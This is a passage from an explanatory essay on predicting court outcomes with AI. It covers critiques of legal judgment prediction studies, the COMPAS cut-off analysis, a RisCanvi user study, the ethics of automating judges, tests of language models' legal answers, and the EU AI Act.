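Some of the other papers report near-perfect results, such as 99 percent for French courts and 98 percent for the European Court of Human Rights. The 12 forecasting papers report between 56 and 79 percent. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because the papers cover different courts and use different kinds of evidence, but the difference is in the same direction as in the paired test. One forecasting study reached 67 percent accuracy using plaintiffs' claims, and another reached 61 percent using complaint documents. Two studies of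 the US Supreme Court reached about 70 percent without using any text, relying on case details that experts had coded by hand. Chen and Eagel's ICAIL 2017 paper on asylum decisions reported the highest figure, 79 percent, using inputs that included the weather and news trends.

The survey also criticises work from the field's own venues. At JURIX 2022, Galli and colleagues, including Lagioia and Sartor, presented a system for Italian tax decisions. Its website lets people enter their own claims and get a prediction, but Medvedeva and McBride say the team had neither trained nor tested the system on such claims.

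### Predictions without reasons

Weather data may improve a forecast of an asylum decision, but a lawyer could not cite the weather to a judge as a reason for the decision. Bench-Capon raised this kind of objection in *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law* (2020), which defends the hand-built models of reasoning that the field began with. He wrote that in law "the explanation is what matters", and that a prediction without legal reasons is of little use, however often it is right.

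Bench-Capon's example is one of the topics from the 2016 study, a list of 20 words and phrases that counted towards a violation of the right to a fair trial. It includes "court", "applicant" and "judgment", as well as "January", "February" and "September". He doubted that a legal expert would have expected such a list, or that the Court would find it a persuasive argument.

The example is slightly unfair to Aletras and colleagues, who had matched several of their topics to known patterns in the case law, such as the Court's tendency not to treat long prison sentences as inhuman. The months may also have an explanation, because many complaints under Article 6 are about delay, and judgments about delay are full of dates. Even so, the dates would only indicate what the case was about, and a court would still have to say why the delay was too long.

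Bench-Capon also argued that machine learning relies on past decisions, whereas a judge who decides a hard case may make a new rule. The falling accuracy on later cases in the 2020 study fits this argument but does not prove that changes in the law were the cause. He added that past decisions contain errors and prejudice, citing research suggesting that more than 20 percent of decisions under a Dutch welfare law were wrong. A program that predicts such decisions accurately has to reproduce the mistakes, which makes it a bad model for deciding new claims.

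His comparison of success rates is less convincing. He put machine learning at about 80 percent and said that hand-built systems often exceed 90. But Medvedeva and McBride point out that one such system, which Bench-Capon built with Collenette and Atkinson for cases on the right to a fair trial, requires the user to answer questions that only a judge can settle with authority. Part of the decision therefore goes in as input. This resembles the fault in the studies that read the facts section and makes the higher percentage hard to interpret.

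The journal's thirty-year review introduces the 2020 study as a representative example of predicting outcomes with machine learning. Bench-Capon wrote the review's commentary on that study. The review also covers a 2021 paper by Branting and colleagues that partly addresses his objection. Their program uses machine learning to find the legally relevant factors in a text, so that the field's older methods can build an explanation from them.

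In 2020 Bench-Capon expected support for legal decisions to remain resistant to the new AI. That was reasonable for the classifiers he was discussing but is now out of date. The language models of 2025 and 2026 can write a legal argument in ordinary prose, apply a rule to facts and answer objections. At ICAIL 2023, Jiang and Yang were already prompting language models to set out their predictions as legal syllogisms, which derive a conclusion from a rule and the facts.

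Fluent reasons may be legally unsound, and the prediction may not depend on them. In 2023, Medvedeva and McBride knew of no system whose explanations were grounded in law, concerned future judgments and had passed a suitable test of soundness. They also think the need for reasons depends on the user, because a lawyer can supply her own but someone without a lawyer could hardly make sense of a prediction given without reasons.

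### Forecasting from earlier documents

Some researchers now forecast cases that are still pending. *Identification, Categorisation and Forecasting of Court Decisions* (Medvedeva, 2022) presents JURI Says, a website that does this for the European Court of Human Rights, using the Court's early summaries. The reported accuracy of this approach is between 60 and 75 percent. The summaries exist only once the Court has taken up a complaint, so a forecast might help an applicant decide whether to settle, but it comes too late to help anyone decide whether to apply. In 2015 the Court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications and gave 891 judgments, so most applicants never reach the stage these studies cover.

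Researchers outside the field have also remained interested in prediction. Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024) offer a benchmark for predicting outcomes in the UK Employment Tribunal in *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, and argue that knowing the likely result improves access to justice. To test whether a model serves that purpose, researchers have to give it the kind of text that a worker has before the hearing. Steffek (2026) lists a further paper in the talk *AI-based Court Outcome Prediction*, on "shortcut learning", the tendency of a model to rely on incidental clues instead of the substance of a case.

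Language models are harder to test fairly because the internet text they were trained on may include the judgment. A model could then reproduce the result even if researchers show it only documents from before the decision. For other reasons, Medvedeva and McBride recommend that researchers collect documents from pending cases, have the program forecast the outcomes, and wait for the court to rule. This design would also deal with the problem of judgments in the training data.

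## What courts may use predictions for

A court that receives a risk score still has to decide how high a risk justifies keeping someone in jail. A low cut-off means jailing more people who would have done no harm, and a high one means releasing more people who go on to commit crimes. Northpointe's manual for COMPAS leaves the cut-off to the user. But *Code is law* (Engel, Linhardt and Schubert 2024), a paper in the field's journal, argues that the software hides much of this choice from the judge and is biased against defendants of every race.

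### Who sets the balance between errors

Engel and colleagues had records for 5,759 people from Broward County and set aside 1,440 of them for testing. Of this test group, 514 reoffended within two years and 926 did not. The researchers counted the mistakes a judge would make by detaining everyone at or above a given score. The table also shows the result of releasing everyone, which follows from the same counts.

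| Rule | Wrongly detained | Wrongly released | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain from score 4 up | 577 | 73 | 790 |
| Detain from score 7 up | 239 | 275 | 926 |
| Release everyone | 0 | 514 | 926 |
| The researchers' correction (average) | 165 | 313 | 962 |

With a cut-off of 4, more than half of the people in jail would be there needlessly. The number of correct decisions peaks at a cut-off of 9, and Engel and colleagues call any lower cut-off biased against the defendant. Lowering the cut-off from 7 to 4, for instance, catches 202 more reoffenders but jails 338 more people who would not have reoffended.

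Calling this bias assumes that the two errors are equally bad. A court that thinks a wrongful release is twice as bad as a wrongful detention would prefer the cut-off of 4, because twice 202 is more than 338. Engel and colleagues write that giving both errors equal weight is a value judgment, so it is odd to treat every other weighting as a bias. The court, not the tool, also sets the cut-off. Northpointe labels a score of 4 low risk (the paper calls it medium), so a court that detained people who scored 4 or higher would be ignoring the company's labels.

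Engel and colleagues also simulated populations in which every risk estimate was exactly right. Low cut-offs still led to many needless detentions when most people were low-risk, so a tool with perfect risk estimates would show the same "bias".

Their complaint that judges do not know what they are choosing is stronger. A decile score is a rank, and a judge could easily mistake it for a probability. By the paper's conversion, a score of 4 means a risk of roughly 23 to 28 percent, and the risk passes 50 percent only at about score 9. Accuracy peaks when detention starts at that score, because a prediction that someone will reoffend is more likely to be right than wrong only when the risk is above 50 percent. US federal law requires "clear and convincing evidence" before a judge may detain someone as dangerous. Yet of the 478 people who scored 7 or more, exactly half did not reoffend in two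 years, which is longer than most people wait for trial. A high score alone could hardly meet that standard.

These counts come from decile scores that Engel and colleagues rebuilt from the raw scores, because they did not know which comparison groups the company had used. The counts are therefore not exactly the same as those for the scores judges saw.

Their correction uses a small neural network for each cut-off, trained to predict from a defendant's record and COMPAS result whether that result was a mistake. Compared with a cut-off of 7, the correction wrongly detains 74 fewer people and wrongly releases 38 more. But it makes only 36 more right decisions than releasing everyone, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. It also leaves a gap between black and white defendants, which it was not designed to close.

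The corrected results hardly change with the cut-off, so a cautious judge who picks 4 makes about the same decisions as a lenient one who picks 9. In this form, the correction removes the choice that Engel and colleagues want to make explicit. They present it only as a proof of concept and say that developers could adjust it to whatever balance a legislature wanted.

They want legislatures, or courts where the constitution allows it, to set that balance openly. This proposal does not depend on the claim of bias, because every cut-off trades the liberty of some people against the safety of others, and there is no agreed way to value either. Some people would reject the trade because they think the state may never jail a harmless person to protect others. A company has no democratic authority to settle this question, and a judge who sees only the word "medium" may not notice that the question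 exists.

### What people do with a score

The error counts above were calculated as if judges always follow the score, but people may ignore a score or follow it only sometimes. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, using a machine learning version of RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool. They recruited 541 people online and 68 people with relevant backgrounds: 25 data science students and practitioners, 4 criminology students, and 39 professionals recruited through the Catalan justice department, some of whom use RisCanvi at work.

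Each participant read 11 cases adapted from real prison records and estimated the risk of reoffending. Most then saw the tool's estimate and could change their own. Some saw the risk as a percentage and others as a score out of 10. The table gives average AUCs for three of the groups.

| Participants | Percentage, before | Percentage, after | Score out of 10, before | Score out of 10, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
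| Online, second round | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 25 professionals | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 14 more professionals | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Everyone in the table did better after seeing the tool's estimate, especially when it came as a percentage. But the gains probably overstate the benefit. In the second online round, a control group that never saw the tool reached 0.65, compared with 0.67 for those who had its help. Portela and colleagues suggest that people who expected help put less effort into their first answer. However, the control group had only 17 members, and few of the differences between groups with and without the tool were statistically significant.

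On the same cases, the tool alone had an AUC of 0.75. The online participants would therefore have done better to copy its estimates than to combine them with their own. Only the 25 professionals did about as well as the tool, and only when they saw percentages. The 11 cases included three reoffenders, so ranking one pair of cases differently changes a participant's AUC by about 0.04. The results are too imprecise to show that professionals improve on the tool's predictions.

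Most participants with criminal justice backgrounds wanted an expert to make the final decision. Asked to choose among five levels of automation, 48 percent of them wanted the tool to suggest one option that the expert could replace, and 38 percent wanted it to offer several options and leave the risk level to the expert. Most groups wanted slightly less automation after the experiment than before, but the 14 additional professionals wanted slightly more.

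In group discussions, professionals said they valued the tool for training new staff and for checking their own judgment in difficult cases. They also admitted that when rating a prisoner, they sometimes offset a high value on one item with a low value on another so that the final score matched the risk they already had in mind. A judge who treats such a score as an independent check on the professional's opinion may be counting the same opinion twice. The psychologists worried that judges would discard their reports and rely on the score.

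The discussions also showed why the cut-off should be decided openly. The criminal justice experts regarded a risk above 30 percent as high, while some data scientists did not consider even 50 percent high, so two people could agree on a prisoner's risk and still disagree about release. Portela and colleagues did not test judges, and the answers did not affect whether anyone was released.

### Justice in the single case

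A risk score estimates something a judge would otherwise have to estimate, so it makes sense to ask which does it better. Programs that predict the judgment itself are different, because a judge's job is to decide the case, not to guess what judges will do. Prakken (2024) draws this distinction in *What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?*, a talk at JURIX. He quotes a Dutch judge who said in 2018 that judges would soon have to explain why they had departed from an algorithm's prediction.

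That demand makes sense only if the prediction shows what a competent judge would normally decide. *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* (Bex and Prakken, ICAIL 2021) argues that a prediction does not show this. If a program was right in 85 percent of its test cases, that rate will hold for future cases only if judges keep deciding on the same grounds, the mix of cases stays the same, and the program was right for the right reasons.

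Even if all of that holds, the 85 percent describes a large class of cases, and to apply it to a single case, the judge would have to assume that nothing else about that case matters. In an example from Prakken's talk, 98 percent of Italians eat pasta every week, and Claudia is Italian but has a pasta allergy. Anyone who knows about the allergy would be foolish to put her chance of eating pasta at 98 percent. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A judge who has read the file always knows more about the case than the predicted outcome and so, according to Bex and Prakken, should consider the particulars and ignore the prediction.

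Their second paper, *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, from JURIX 2021, discusses an objection from Giovanni Sartor. He had asked them what would follow if research showed that judges who always followed the program made fewer mistakes overall. Bex and Prakken accept that following it would then be rational if the aim were to minimise mistakes in the long run. A bank reasons this way about loans because it cares about its total losses and can accept misjudging some customers, but the customer wants the bank to look at her own situation.

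Bex and Prakken think that most legal procedures support the customer's position, because they require the judge to consider the details of the case and give reasons. In their view, whether the law should change is a question of legal policy. They add that nobody has yet built a program that reduces judges' errors in this way, and that doing so may require major technical advances.

They also reject the idea that predictions would make courts more consistent in a desirable way. If every judge had to follow the same program, they would all decide a given case the same way, and the program's accuracy would rise to 100 percent even if its predictions were legally wrong. If judges only consulted the program, they would learn little about whether they were treating similar cases alike, because two nearly identical texts can differ on the one point that matters in law.

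Like Bench-Capon, they think only a legal explanation can help a judge. Whatever the program's success rate, a judge can check whether a suggested reason is sound, as she would an argument in a law journal. The need for a legal explanation rules out programs that rely on word patterns or on facts such as the judge's name, and favours those that work with legally relevant factors.

The argument against bare predictions goes a little too far. A program's prediction can still be useful to a judge who knows more than the program. A simple calculation shows this for 1,000 cases with two possible outcomes, where the judge is right 90 percent of the time, the program is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent.

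| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 720 | 180 |
| Judge wrong | 80 | 20 |

The judge and the program disagree in 260 cases, and the judge is right in 180 of them, or 69 percent. A disagreement gives her a good reason to reread the file, but she should not simply switch to the program's answer. Rereading those 260 files would cover 80 of her 100 mistakes, and she would not need an explanation from the program to know which files to reread.

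But in practice the program's errors are unlikely to be independent of the judge's, because a program trained on past judgments also learns the mistakes in them. In the extreme case, the program is wrong whenever the judge is, and every disagreement is a false alarm. Bex and Prakken also fear that judges would feel pressure to accept the prediction, or would think less hard about the case.

The biggest difficulty is that "right" means legally correct in the calculation, while a predictor's published accuracy usually measures agreement with past rulings. Few of the studies forecast rulings before they were made. Doctors can compare an algorithm for detecting skin cancer with a human specialist because examining the cells settles who was right, but courts have no such test. A published accuracy of 80 percent therefore cannot go into the table above until someone, such as a panel of lawyers,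 has judged the predictions on their legal merits.

Researchers can test whether a program improves decisions, and the field used to do so more often. Prakken's talk describes Tessec, a rule-based program for Dutch officials who decide on social benefits. Before its introduction, 34 of 50 cases contained errors, and afterwards 18 of 50 did. A before-and-after comparison cannot exclude other causes, but it measures usefulness more directly than agreement with old decisions does. Such tests may be becoming more common again. In *Transdisciplinary research as a way forward in AI & Law*, Bex (2023) informally counted that year's journal articles about applications and found that at least 30 percent involved users or experts in the evaluation. A 2015 analysis had found that only 7 percent evaluated usability.

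### Limits on research and limits on use

Other researchers have asked whether anyone should build such programs at all. In 2019, Chen and colleagues published a system that predicts prison terms from Chinese court records. Leins, Lau and Baldwin then questioned whether researchers should publish such work, partly because a court might use such a system on real defendants.

Tsarapatsanis and Aletras, who both worked on the 2016 study of the European Court of Human Rights, defend publication in *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text* (2021). They argue that academic freedom creates a presumption in favour of research, and that critics must show a real and significant risk of harm, not just a possible one. They also warn against judging researchers everywhere by European ideas of privacy, especially when the court records are already public.

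They considered it very unlikely that a court would use the prison-term system, though they admitted that they were not experts on China. That view looks less secure now, because Bex wrote in 2023 that China was encouraging and deploying outcome prediction in its courts. This does not show that any court used the prison-term system, but it makes the critics' worry less speculative. The case for academic freedom also has no bearing on whether a court may use what researchers publish.

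In *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2024) conclude that nobody should automate judges with current technology. They concentrate on common law countries such as England and the United States, where a judge's decision can bind later courts. They share Bench-Capon's doubt that a program trained on past decisions can develop the law. A program also cannot assess a witness from text alone, and they think the models of the time could not justify decisions to the public.

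Better technology may solve these problems, but Valvoda and colleagues also raise objections that would apply even to a program as capable as a human judge. A single system would concentrate power now divided among thousands of judges who check one another, and one error in it could spread to every court. It would also be harder to say who was responsible for a bad decision.

The argument is weaker for lower courts that mostly apply settled rules. Valvoda and colleagues discuss a proposal to automate those courts and have human judges hear the appeals, but they worry that human reviewers would overestimate the program and defer to it.

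They would rather see researchers build tools for lawyers, who answer to their clients, compete with one another and do not make law. The success of these tools is also easier to measure, because a good argument is one that persuades a judge. But a program built to persuade judges may become good at persuading them of things that are wrong, a drawback the paper does not discuss.

### Language models as judges

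Users can ask a language model to decide a case as well as predict its result, but early tests found the models unreliable. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, presented at ICAIL, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions based on real disputes and asked leading models which party should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 each sometimes changed their answer when asked exactly the same question again, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. In *LLMS on TRIAL*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on Chinese criminal cases. They changed one legally irrelevant fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial online, and compared the sentences. These changes affected the sentences across the models, often in a consistent direction, and the bias was strongest for demographic facts. Newer and larger models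 were not significantly fairer, and models whose sentences were closer to the real ones tended to be more biased. Newer models have since replaced those in the first study, so its results may no longer hold, but the second study gives a reason to test each new model for bias rather than assume it is fairer.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Law enforcement authorities may still assess the risk of reoffending with AI that draws on more than these, but the Act classes such systems as high-risk, along with AI that helps judges research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case. High-risk systems have to meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight, although the Act does not specify how a court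 should weigh a wrongful detention against a wrongful release. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027.
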